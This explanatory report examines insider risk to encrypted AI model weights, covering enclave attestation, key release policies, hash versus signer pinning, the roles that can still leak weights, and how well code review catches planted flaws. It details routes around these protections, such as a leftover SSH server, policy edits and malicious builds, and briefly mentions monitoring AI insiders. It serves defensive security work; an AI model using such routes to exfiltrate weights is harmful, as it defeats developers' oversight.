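# Insider risk from the people who write, build and approve the code that can decrypt AI model weights

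## How weights are tied to approved code, and who keeps power over them

Insider risk is the danger that someone an organization trusts with access will abuse that access or let an outsider use it. At a company that builds large AI models, the most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can encrypt the weights so that only a sealed part of a computer can decrypt them, and only while it runs software the developer has approved. Most employees, and most staff of the cloud company that owns the machines, can then no longer copy the weights. The people who write, compile or sign the approved software still can, as can those who decide which software is approved.

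### Why a copied file is a lasting loss

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights, which take up terabytes when stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, explains why this file deserves more protection than anything else the developer owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and anyone who wanted to reproduce either model would also have needed the data and the methods. A thief with the file needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of its calculations. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and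 the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The dollar figures are for models from 2023, but the large gap between what it takes to train a model and what it takes to run a stolen one does not depend on the exact amounts.

The owner also cannot make stolen weights useless, as it could a stolen password by changing it. The thief keeps a working copy of the model and can run it without restrictions or monitoring and pass on further copies. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and possibly a second, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

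Some properties of model weights help the defender. Terabytes of data take time to move, and RAND expected the models' size to make copying easier to notice. Weights can also be kept on a few well-guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasted weights with research know-how, which is held in conversations, documents and people's heads.

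In ordinary storage, many people can reach the weights file. Anyone with read permission can copy it, and anyone who can grant that permission can arrange to copy it. Encrypting the disk gives limited protection, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers to compute. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, was still too immature for large models in 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. So the server must decrypt the weights into memory before it can answer any queries. The operating system can then read them, as can every engineer with administrator rights on that server and any cloud staff who control the hypervisor, the software layer that divides one physical machine among several customers. RAND advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with authorized access to weights, but on an ordinary server that number can't fall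 to zero, because somebody has to administer the machine.

### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, uses hardware isolation to prevent the host's operating system and administrators from reading its memory. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends similar protection to graphics processors, which do most of a model's arithmetic. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

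The same team ran a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an H100 enclave, so the technique already works with weights that a leading developer guards, though on Google's own cloud. Attempts at a common standard are less mature. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

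Isolation alone proves nothing to a remote party, because whoever runs the machine could leave the protection off and claim otherwise, alter the program before loading it, or load a different one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of this isolation, lists all three possibilities. The remedy starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that an enclave loads. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one bit of the input gives a completely different string. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the string is 384 bits long and prints as 96 characters.

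An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of the running code's measurement. The chip derives its signing key from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. In Amazon's version, Nitro Enclaves, the hypervisor produces the signed document, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, so a customer trusts Amazon instead of Intel or AMD.

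### One key release, step by step

The developer now needs a key management service (KMS) to release a decryption key based on an attestation. A KMS holds encryption keys and uses or releases them only as its policy allows. Developers usually use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays inside the KMS, encrypts the data key. The KMS therefore processes only the few dozen bytes of the data key rather than terabytes of weights. Storage holds the weights and the data key only in encrypted form, so a thief who copies everything there can't read either.

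The KMS also holds a key release policy, the rule saying which attested code may obtain the data key. A release then goes like this:

1. A program on the host machine starts the enclave and loads the approved image, the package of software that will run the model.
2. The hardware measures the image as it loads.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in its protected memory. The public key goes into an attestation, which the hardware signs together with the measurement.
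4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS. The host relays the message.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If they do not match, it refuses.
6. If they match, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to the temporary public key, and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside its own memory.

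The host carries every message in this exchange, so the reply is encrypted to the enclave's temporary public key, and an administrator who records it cannot decrypt it. The public key has to be inside the signed statement, because otherwise the host could substitute its own key and read the reply. Trask and colleagues also have the checking party supply a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can replay an old one. On Amazon's cloud, the enclave attaches its attestation to the request and the KMS checks the measurements against the key's policy, as AWS documents. The KMS then returns its answer encrypted to the enclave's public key.

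No staff member ever handles the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a change from "knowing the key" to having authorization in the policy.

### What an attestation leaves open

The KMS decides whether to release the data key by checking a measurement, which identifies the code but doesn't show what it does. Trask and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose the image includes an SSH server, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely, and nobody has turned on the firewall. The hardware measures the whole image and signs a genuine attestation. If the policy lists that measurement, the KMS releases the data key. An administrator can then log in and change the running code, which puts the weights within reach. The hash that everyone checked still matches the original image, and every check has worked as designed. The SSH server could be there by accident, since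 engineers use remote login to repair servers and could easily leave it in an image after debugging.

The security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves*, "Nothing stops the enclave code from disclosing any information to the outside world." *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), defines a trusted computer as one that guarantees the behavior of a "correctly constructed" program, so its guarantee also depends on the code.

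Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, trace the problem to the design of enclaves. The hardware guards private memory and records the code present at launch, but it does not limit the channels through which data leaves. A server that runs a model needs such channels to send its answers. Secrecy therefore depends on all the code inside the enclave that can reach these channels. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. Trask and colleagues include the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the start-up system, the container software and the application itself. A flaw in any one of these layers, or code deliberately added to it, can expose the weights.

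The party checking an attestation may know little about the code it covers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that cloud customers often receive evidence about the hardware and launch state but have little or no view of the code that executes. The problem is worse with closed-source software. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the checking party can confirm that software with a given hash is running but cannot rule out a backdoor. A developer can read its own source code, but its key management service (KMS) only checks whether a 96-character hash matches one that an employee supplied.

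Researchers are trying to make attestations carry more information. Imamura proposes running automated audits of the source code inside an enclave, which then signs the verdicts together with a hash of the source. The prototype ran Bandit, which scans Python code for security faults. Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones, and that the approach assumes the audit tools are good. A clean verdict is fairly weak evidence when an insider knows which scanner the company uses.

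Al Sadi and colleagues take a different approach with MICA, an extension that restricts the channels themselves and includes the restrictions in the attestation. Their prototype for Arm processors enlarged the trusted computing base by 7 percent. MICA would let a developer stop trusting the components in the middle of a chain of enclaves. The developer would still have to trust the component that sends answers to users, and somebody would still have to write the restrictions.

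### Pinning a hash or pinning a signer

A key release policy can identify approved code by hash pinning, which means accepting only one exact measurement. AWS supports this through a value named PCR0, and Intel's SGX through one named MRENCLAVE. Any change to the image produces a new measurement, so a new release cannot obtain the data key until someone edits the policy. The policy administrator, meaning anyone who can change a key release policy or change who may edit it, therefore decides which releases can obtain the key. If an engineer secretly adds something to the code, the altered release cannot obtain the key until an administrator enters its hash. An administrator who enters the hash without asking what changed also approves the hidden addition.

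Editing the policy for every release is tedious when releases are frequent, and cloud companies offer signer pinning as the convenient alternative. The policy then accepts any code signed with a given key (PCR8 at AWS, MRSIGNER in SGX). A new release needs a signature but no policy edit, so the signer can approve new code alone. Microsoft's *Claim sets*, a guide to its attestation service, recommends checking the signer because even a trivial modification changes the code hash. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with a check on the role assigned to the host machine, for flexibility.

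An AI developer may well have one team that signs releases and another that administers keys. In that case, switching from hashes to signatures to identify approved code removes the key team's veto over each release, and anyone who steals the signing key gains the signer's power. Google argues, in a tutorial for its Confidential Space service, that the switch doesn't weaken security because "the trust boundaries remain the same." That is true in the tutorial's example, where an imaginary Primus Bank owns the data, audits the code, signs the image and sets the policy, so the switch only moves a decision within the bank.

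Some designers give up the convenience of checking only the signer. Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform for enclaves, is designed for users who do not trust whoever built the software, so a check on the signer is not enough. A sample policy from Intel requires both the right code hash and the right signer. It also requires debug mode to be off, because a debuggable enclave exposes its memory. Such a policy stops a signer from acting alone, but a policy administrator can still delete either condition. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore in effect decrypt the weights, whether the policy checks the code hash, the signer or both.

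### The people who remain

Code authors and reviewers keep power over the weights because they determine what the enclave does with them once it has them. Build operators keep it because they run the machines that turn source code into an image, and the hardware measures only the image. If the source is public and the build gives identical results each time, outsiders can check the image against the source by rebuilding the program, but Trail of Bits observed that hardly anyone does. Signers and policy administrators decide which image receives the data key.

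All of them depend on chip makers, who put the secrets into the chips, issue the certificates, and write low-level firmware that customers cannot rebuild or inspect. If the secrets leak, or a manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attestation no longer proves anything. Trask and colleagues regard this exposure as unavoidable but narrower than it sounds, because every customer gets the same firmware and an operator cannot vary it to target one victim. They do not apply this reasoning to the layers above, where the software differs between deployments and a developer's own staff work. In a small infrastructure team, one engineer might write that software, run the build and hold the signing key.

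## The 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

In their June 2025 white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic built the key exchange described above into a full design for inference, which means running a trained model on users' queries. The design covers the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the weights beforehand, and the environment in which staff write and build the enclave's code. The parties are a model owner, who trained the model; a data owner, who sends it queries; and a service provider, usually a cloud company, which supplies the machines.

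### An attacker who controls everything outside the enclave

Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker fully controls every machine and network outside the enclave, including the host that launches it and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker may have broken in or may be an insider who already had access, so a host administrator gets no more trust than someone who has stolen that administrator's password.

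This strict assumption is useful because it removes the need to trust whole departments. But it covers only what is outside the enclave, and a developer whose code runs inside doesn't need control of the host to mount an attack. The threat model also treats each party as a single actor, so it doesn't clearly account for an employee of the model owner who works against the company. The white paper's list of risks, discussed below, partly fills that gap.

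### A loader that rarely changes

The program inside the enclave decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers queries. All its traffic passes through the host, so an attacker there can pose as any server the enclave contacts. If the enclave has a bug in how it reads replies, or fails to check a server's certificate, the attacker might take over the enclave or intercept its exchange with the KMS.

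The enclave's code is not secret, and anyone who obtains the image can reverse-engineer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore call for a generic loader, a program that contains nothing specific to one model and receives the weights and architecture as encrypted input. The same image can then run many models and might not need frequent changes.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs were concerned about reverse engineering, but a stable loader would also help against insiders, because every release gives someone another chance to add code that leaks the weights. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) also calls for editing the key release policy twice per release, once before deployment to admit the new measurement and once afterwards to remove the old one. A team that ships its loader twice a year has time to read each change slowly, which a team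 that ships every week probably doesn't.

It is less clear how stable a loader can be in practice. The image may also hold a Linux kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch, and the white paper lists flaws in both among the dangers to the enclave. Each security patch to them requires a new release. If many models share one loader, a single bad release exposes all of them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require that the program use the decrypted weights only as needed for inference. People have to check this by reading the code.

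The design covers the link between a processor and one AI chip, but not the connections between AI chips. This leaves a gap for the largest models, because a model with terabytes of weights has to run on many chips at once. The design allows either chips with their own protection, like Nvidia's H100, or unprotected chips attached to an enclave on the main processor. The white paper describes the second arrangement as "not airtight", because the data crosses to the chip unencrypted.

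### Weights before they reach the enclave

The provisioning procedure encrypts a finished model so that the owner can keep it in ordinary storage. Until then, the weights are stored unencrypted wherever training ended, so an engineer who can read the training cluster's storage can copy them without tampering with an enclave. The white paper does not cover training, fine-tuning, interpretability research or backups, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup could defeat the design's protections.

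For the most dangerous models, Anthropic and Pattern Labs consider denying even the owner direct access to the weights, starting with initial training. These models need SL4 or SL5, the top two of RAND's five security levels, which cover attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states. One way to deny access is to harden the training servers, encrypt the weights and destroy the unencrypted copy. Administrators of those servers could still copy the weights before they are destroyed, and an unencrypted copy left behind by mistake would be an easy target. The other way is to train the model inside an enclave, but the white paper doesn't work out how.

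At these levels RAND also wants the encryption key to be created and kept inside an enclave, which in effect puts the KMS there too. It wants the code in the enclave to be specified in advance, audited and signed. Researchers at a company that did this could use the weights only through approved code. The people who write and approve that code would matter more than before, because the other routes to the weights would be closed.

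Two further suggestions are that the owner log every use of the KMS to decrypt weights and, for especially risky models, keep the KMS offline until a server needs to load the model. Keeping it offline would give an insider only a short window to misuse it, at a time when colleagues were expecting activity.

The encrypted file should also have some protection, because a thief can store it and wait for someone to break the encryption or compromise the KMS. A host administrator could copy it today and look for a willing colleague on the key team next year.

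### Who owns and builds the code

Because no party trusts the others, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code. They offer two styles of ownership. In the shared-source style, the model owner and the service provider jointly own the code and can both read it. In the open-source style, anyone can read it, including the users whose data the enclave handles.

Either style gives the code at least one reader who doesn't work for the author's employer. This helps protect the weights, but only to a limited extent. In the shared-source style, the service provider audits the code for leaks of customers' data. Checking for leaks of the weights is left to the model owner, whose staff include the possible insider. Open source could add readers with no stake in either company, if any chose to review the code.

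A clean source audit also proves little if the build adds something afterwards. The white paper calls the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" and warns that a party that controls the build can break the others' assurance. It recommends that the other parties repeat the build and compare results or, if they can't, use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source. The builder should also start from an empty base image and include only the libraries the loader needs. The build tools need checking too. The white paper cites a 2016 talk by the security researchers Aumasson and Merino, who showed an enclave build setup that downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to that network could have replaced the tools with malicious ones.

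### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify risks by their source. Systemic risks are inherent in the components the system relies on, such as enclave hardware, the hypervisor, the AI chips and the cryptography. They include sabotage at a supplier. A model owner can do little about them except watch for announcements and install patches, though RAND recommends that model owners at SL5 employ experts to look for unknown flaws in these components.

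Introduced risks come from how the owner designs, builds and configures its own system. Examples include a debug mode left available, an overly permissive policy, and an old enclave that can still obtain the key despite a known flaw. The white paper recommends security reviews, several layers of defense, and red teams, who are authorized to attack the system to find its weak points.

Most of the powers of the model owner's staff fall under the white paper's category of introduced risks. The paper lists recruiting an insider as one way an attacker could gain control of the decryption policy. Its entry on development covers compromised workstations, which an intruder could use to insert malicious code into the enclave program. A dishonest developer could add the same code from an uncompromised workstation. The paper sorts risks by location, so an honest mistake and a deliberately planted flaw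 fall into the same category, although a security review is much better at finding the mistake, especially if the person who planted the flaw helps run the review.

### NVIDIA's division of powers

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture, a template for others to build from, titled *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. As NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains, it lets AI developers place proprietary models in environments that their customers control. The host administrator whom the developer must guard against therefore usually works for the customer. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, one chapter of the architecture, divides control among seven parties:

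| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the enclave image, key release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | What data may enter, who may use the service, what it keeps | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware, networks, enclave launches | Unencrypted weights, model keys, enclave memory |
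| Supplier of enclave software | Attestation and measurement tools, start-up code | Production model keys, unless it runs a trusted key service |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, permissions | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, key release policy, KMS settings | Host administration, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Model internals, administrative control |

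The table separates organizations, not employees, so one row covers everyone at the model provider, from the engineer who writes the image's code to the person who decides which image may have the key. A parallel NVIDIA chapter for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, shows this concentration of control more clearly by assigning the serving code, the image and the approved measurements to the model provider. The key release policy appears in two rows of the table above because the model provider defines it and the key-release authority enforces it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives the model provider control of that policy when the aim is to protect the model.

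NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against a malicious image supplied by the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the enclave, or a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. It also does not cover applications that log users' data, physical attacks, or side channels, which leak information through signs such as timing. NVIDIA probably lists malicious images because customers fear that the provider will steal their data, but the provider is also exposed if one of its own engineers plants malicious code in the image.

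The architecture limits what an image may hold. Under NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds the image in a controlled pipeline and disables remote login in it, which rules out the forgotten SSH server described earlier. Any emergency access needs separate approval.

A different NVIDIA arrangement, meant for AI labs that run dedicated hosts, may suit frontier developers better but protects them less against their own staff. It keeps the infrastructure owner outside the trusted boundary but leaves the lab's own host software and administrators inside, so the lab still depends on its administrators' honesty.

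### What each role can do alone

The next table splits the model provider's row into separate jobs and adds the people who run the machines. It assumes an enclave that shuts out the host, a different person in each job and, unless noted, hash pinning. A dagger marks an inference from the designs, and all other entries follow the white paper or NVIDIA's architecture.

| Role | Can do alone | Needs someone else to | Trace left |
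|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Write code that would leak the weights | Pass the change in review†; approve the new measurement | The change in the source history† |
| Reviewer | Let a harmful change through† | Write the change and approve the measurement† | A recorded approval, identical to that for an honest mistake† |
| Build operator | Add code to the image that is absent from the source | Approve the new measurement | A mismatch, visible to anyone who can repeat the build exactly |
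| Signer | Under signer pinning, approve any code† | Under hash pinning, edit the policy† | A signature on the image, and signing logs if the owner keeps them† |
| Policy administrator | Permit decryption outside the enclave | Supply the encrypted weights, if the administrator cannot reach storage† | The policy version in key release logs |
| Host administrator | Stop the service, copy encrypted weights, tamper with traffic | Open the key release policy or plant a flaw in the enclave† | Launch records and refused key requests |
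| Cloud operator | Decrypt the weights, if the cloud company runs the KMS and stores the file | Open the policy, if the owner runs the KMS elsewhere† | Mainly the cloud company's own logs† |

The policy administrator has the shortest route, because no other employee has to make a mistake or join in. An owner can close that route with dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve an action. A cloud employee who controls the KMS is in a similar position, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders struggle to verify a cloud company's limits on its own operators. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which offers some models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

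The build operator needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague, but this is a weak check. A reviewer reads the source code and a policy administrator sees a hash of the finished program, but in many companies nobody would examine the program itself.

Logs help more against insiders in some roles than in others. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a log entry for each key release or refusal, recording the key, the request and the policy version, so an investigator could see that a key had been released under an altered policy. If the insider instead put code that leaks the weights into an approved image, the log entry would look like an ordinary release to an ordinary enclave. Even a perfect log can't recover stolen weights, so it is mainly useful as a deterrent.

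NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires approval of the policy change after an image update, and documented authority to halt key releases in an emergency. Neither control guarantees that the approver is a different person from the one who made the change.

### What developers have deployed

The white paper and NVIDIA's architecture describe how to build such systems but do not report that a frontier developer has built one. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, presented the white paper as a step toward future deployment. A year later, Anthropic was still publicly arguing for the technology. Clinton (2026), the company's deputy chief information security officer, called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in the abstract of a conference talk. Clinton argued that AI will let defenders find security bugs before software ships, but that this advantage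 would reverse if the model's weights leaked. According to Converge Digest's report *Anthropic* (2026), Clinton also argued that frontier developers need enclaves to protect weights across varied data centers.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had other controls in place under ASL-3, the protections it applies to models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. These included two-party authorization, change management, control over the software on staff computers, and limits on how much data can leave its systems. Two-party authorization could supply the second approver that the policy administrator's row lacks, if it covers key policies. The limit on outgoing data helps against every role in the table, because stealing the weights means moving terabytes of data out, whichever role made the theft possible.

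The closest later account is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, but without equally strict physical security, and had begun moving some of the controls into production. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolated networks are different from enclaves, and Anthropic did not mention enclaves for weights in the October update. To avoid helping attackers, Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version, so it might have deployed more than it describes.

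The roadmap also includes a plan directly relevant to the traces in the table. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses, documents an actual product that uses enclaves to protect customers' prompts and the model's responses, rather than the model's weights. In its *Security Model*, Cohere promises that its own operators cannot read these prompts and responses, and it lists a malicious insider at Cohere among the threats that the product should withstand. Customers must still trust the build pipeline, the container policy and the images, which Cohere makes open source so that customers can audit them. Customers are outside the company and have a strong reason to check its code, because they could be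 harmed if their prompts were exposed, whereas a company protecting its own weights would be checking its own staff.

Such products may still lead companies to protect weights with enclaves sooner. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives roughly 70 percent odds that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds for users' data by mid-2027. The protections for users' prompts could then also cover the companies' weights.

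## The GPU inference stack: how much code must be trusted, and what review can catch

An engineer who wants to hide a leak in enclave code must get it past whoever reviews the change. The reviewer's chance of catching it depends partly on how much other code there is to understand, and a GPU server runs a great deal of code. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, another chapter of the company's reference architecture, requires every component that can read the unencrypted weights to sit inside the attested boundary. All of that software belongs to the trusted computing base, including some that doesn't use the weights but runs with enough privilege to read them.

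### What can read the weights

Software inside the enclave, here a whole virtual machine, decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the graphics processor (GPU). These layers can reach them on the way:

| Layer | Its access to the weights | Who writes it | Size or openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Decrypts data arriving at the GPU | NVIDIA | Closed |
| Guest kernel (Linux) | Can read the virtual machine's memory | Thousands of outside contributors | 32.4 million lines of code, most of them unused on any one machine |
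| GPU driver and CUDA libraries | Move weights to the GPU and start calculations | NVIDIA | Kernel driver open, CUDA runtime closed |
| Container runtime | Starts the inference server and can open a session beside it | Mostly open-source projects | Mostly open |
| PyTorch or a similar library | Holds the weights as arrays and computes with them | Open-source contributors | 920,576 lines, without the Python part |
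| Inference server, such as vLLM or SGLang | Loads the model, groups queries, returns answers | Open-source contributors or the developer | Nearly 300,000 lines of Python for SGLang |
| Startup scripts | Obtain the key and load the model | The developer | Private and probably short |

The firmware is the hardest layer to check. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how NVIDIA's protection operates on the H100. NVIDIA has published little detail, so they intercepted the traffic between the software and the chip and compared it with the company's patents. They identified several small processors inside the GPU, including one that decrypts incoming data and another that negotiates the keys. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents named different processors as the source of the GPU's attestations, and the team couldn't establish the details. A model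 owner's reviewers would have little more information than the team had.

The virtual machine holds all code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

Newer hardware extends the protected boundary but doesn't reduce the amount of software that must be trusted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that encryption on Blackwell chips also covers the links between GPUs. A model spread over several GPUs can now stay inside the boundary, which closes the gap noted earlier in the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design.

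The line counts for Linux and PyTorch need some care. For *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on a test version of Linux from June 2026. It had about 43.2 million lines, of which about 32.4 million were code rather than comments, blank lines or other files. Drivers make up most of the kernel. AMD's graphics driver alone accounts for 6.35 million lines, and a server with NVIDIA chips can leave it out. The PyTorch figure comes from OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, which excludes tests and third-party libraries. Its publisher makes a rival library and gains if PyTorch looks bloated, but it lists the directories it counted, so anyone can repeat the count.

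The developer's own startup code is far smaller, but each line matters far more. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* puts startup logic, model loading and certificate handling in the same image as the inference server. Thousands of companies run the same Linux kernel, but only one runs these scripts, and perhaps three people have ever read them. In this Kubernetes version of the architecture, the enclave software supplier and the platform operator control the guest system and the key-release configuration, so a model provider that reviewed every line of its own image would still depend on those two parties.

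Kubernetes also gives access to people who wrote none of the code. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a cluster administrator can use a routine command to open a root session in a confidential virtual machine. They therefore add a second attestation, of the application, and release keys only to the application. They also turn off the guest kernel's memory-dump features. In their tests with a small Llama model, these changes added no measurable delay beyond that of the confidential virtual machine. The scheme removes administrators' access but gives some to the people who write its new kernel module and key service.

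### How long the code would take to read

If a server has roughly ten million lines of code after its owner strips out most of the drivers, one careful reading at 400 lines an hour takes 25,000 hours, or about 12.5 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

The rate comes from a study of Cisco programmers by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines over ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, because reviewers of longer changes found far fewer defects per line. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* repeats the study's finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour did better than average, while those who read more than 450 did worse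 than average in 87 percent of cases. Conley thought the study read like a sales pitch because Cisco's reviewers used SmartBear's product.

A deeper weakness is that the study counted the defects reviewers found without knowing how many the code contained. Reviewers may have found few defects in some quick reviews because the code was simple.

Other estimates of review speed make the job longer. The engineer Ganssle concluded from the Cisco data that the best rate is about 300 lines an hour or less, and noted that reviewers tire badly after about an hour, so nobody could keep up the assumed pace for a full working day. Slides published by the US defense industry association NDIA cite an older guideline of about 200 lines an hour, which would double the total to 25 years. Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009) used better controls. It analyzed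 371 and 246 programs from a training method in which programmers review their own work, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Code reviews at that pace still caught only somewhat more than half of the defects.

So 400 lines an hour is a generous assumption for finding ordinary mistakes, and none of these studies measured how slowly someone must read to find a flaw that its author tried to hide. The code also keeps changing. Linux grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the 7.2 test version, by sk's count. At that rate, reading the net growth alone would take about 1,400 hours.

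A company is unlikely to read the whole stack, and probably shouldn't try. A flaw in the public version of Linux or PyTorch endangers many organizations, some of which have good security teams looking for such flaws. Those teams don't review the developer's private changes, build settings and startup scripts. A reviewer with 200 hours would do better to read all of those slowly than to skim a small part of the kernel.

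### Whether reviewers notice planted flaws

The best-known test of code review against a dishonest author was in 2020, when two University of Minnesota researchers sent the Linux kernel's maintainers a handful of patches under false names. The patches offered small fixes, but most would also have introduced a memory bug. Wu and Lu (2021) concluded in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* that a malicious contributor could plant bugs this way in practice. But the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board examined the same patches and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every faulty one. The sample is too small to show how often review catches deliberate bugs.

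Kernel developers then reviewed 435 earlier patches that the university's researchers had apparently written in good faith. They found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 more that later patches had already corrected. So about 15 percent of the patches were faulty when maintainers accepted them.

Reviewers also miss many vulnerabilities in controlled experiments. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants code with a common, easily fixed flaw. Sixty could not find it even after being warned that it was there.

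In *Less Is More* (2022), a follow-up with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain. This suggests that a second reviewer who looks only for ways the weights could get out would be a simple precaution for enclave code.

The participants in these experiments were unfamiliar with the code, which probably lowered their scores. A colleague on the same team knows the code much better but may also trust its author, who knows what that colleague tends to check.

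### Flaws that honest review missed

Inference servers have had serious accidental bugs. In *ShadowMQ* (2025), the security firm Oligo found the same unsafe way of receiving messages in several of them, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Anyone able to reach the exposed connection could have run their own code on the server. The flaw spread because programmers copied code between projects, so reviewers on several teams let through much the same mistake. The security firm Wiz reported in the same year that an outsider with no password could take control of NVIDIA's Triton server by combining flaws in it, and listed model theft among the consequences.

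NVIDIA names vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Triton as programs that may run inside the confidential virtual machine. An attacker who took over one of them would already be past the encryption. Careful configuration can block some of these attacks by closing the connections they use, but the host's administrators can also use any connection left open by mistake.

Ordinary bugs make a planted flaw somewhat harder to recognize. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs reported in five inference engines up to December 2024. More than 35 percent caused symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or unusual performance, so a test that checks only for crashes would miss them. The analysis took over 500 hours, or about half an hour per bug, even though users had already reported every bug and the developers had closed the reports. An investigator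 who finds a suspicious error in code like this has little reason to think it was deliberate.

### Making the trusted part smaller

One remedy is to write less code. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, released a cut-down version of SGLang with about 5,000 lines of Python. *Mini-SGLang* (2025) reports that it ran nearly as fast as the full program in a test that replayed 1,000 requests to a 32-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read it in less than two working days.

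A frontier developer is well placed to do this. Liu and colleagues explain that public inference engines are large partly because they support dozens of model families and many kinds of hardware. A company that serves only its own models on a few kinds of chip needs little of that support. But Mini-SGLang still calls outside libraries for its fast GPU calculations, and the kernel and drivers beneath it are no smaller, so using a small engine like it removes perhaps the easiest few percent of the code that reviewers must read.

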